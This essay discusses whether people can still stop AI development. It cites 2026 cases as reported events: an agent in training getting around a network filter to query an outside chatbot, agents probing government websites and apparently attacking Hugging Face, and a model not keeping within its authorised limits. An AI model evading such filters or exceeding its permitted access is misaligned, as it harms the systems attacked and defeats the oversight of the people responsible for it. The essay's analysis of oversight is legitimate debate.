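In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies showed that they could still halt training and releases. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got around a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then, the Press Trust of India reported, said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government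 websites. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

O'Sullivan calls the safety work of such companies "elaborate safety theatre". These pauses are evidence against that claim, because a company that holds back its next product in a race with rivals is giving up something it wants. They also show that a company can only stop once it notices a problem. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A week's delay may be tolerable when agents are trying to find out how a test works, but it would be much less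 tolerable if they were copying themselves to other computers.

People with the legal authority to stop can also be unable to use it, even when only other humans oppose them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it doubted his candour. O'Sullivan recounts that employees threatened to leave, and that Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company but had no formal control of the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

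Competition makes stopping harder. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The other two require agreement from companies and governments that may not want to slow down.

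On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. The accord may make dangerous behaviour easier to discover, and the public is safer if companies then stop in time, but it gives the public no means of stopping a company that wants to continue.

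### A prediction and a demand

Evans and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion among many people and machines, in which "humans remain in the loop." They recommend institutions that mix people and AI, and compare them to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They also think regulators will need AI of their own, because people using spreadsheets couldn't detect collusion among AI trading systems.

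That last point fits badly with their assurance. If only an AI can detect the collusion, a human regulator has to trust its report. And if it doesn't matter who fills a role, as in their courtroom, nothing in the design reserves any role for a person. The sentence about humans is phrased in the present tense, like a fact, but it works better as a rule that people would have to adopt and enforce.

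Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that "AI is normal technology" is a description of AI now, a prediction about its future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Combining the three is legitimate, since a doctor can both expect a patient to recover and tell him to rest. But the same evidence can affect them differently. If Claude led 90 percent of Anthropic's research in 2028, and the remaining people had only seconds to check each result, this would be strong evidence against the prediction that people will stay in control, but it would make the prescription that they should stay in control more urgent.

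Each side can also influence the outcome it predicts. People who believe that machines will inevitably take over may see no point in a law against it, as O'Sullivan complains, and those who believe that people will always be in the loop may think such a law is unnecessary.

People's control over AI is easier to check than their "involvement", a word that covers both an underpaid labeller and a chief executive. One could ask whether the people in charge of a system learn of a serious fault before it does harm, whether they can halt the system within hours, and whether anybody outside the company can make them do so. In the attack on Hugging Face, the people in charge did not learn of the fault before it did harm. OpenAI's pauses suggest that the company can halt its own work once it decides to. If an outside regulator had the power to order a pause, and a company obeyed such an order against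 its wishes, that would be good evidence that people outside the companies can shape AI too.
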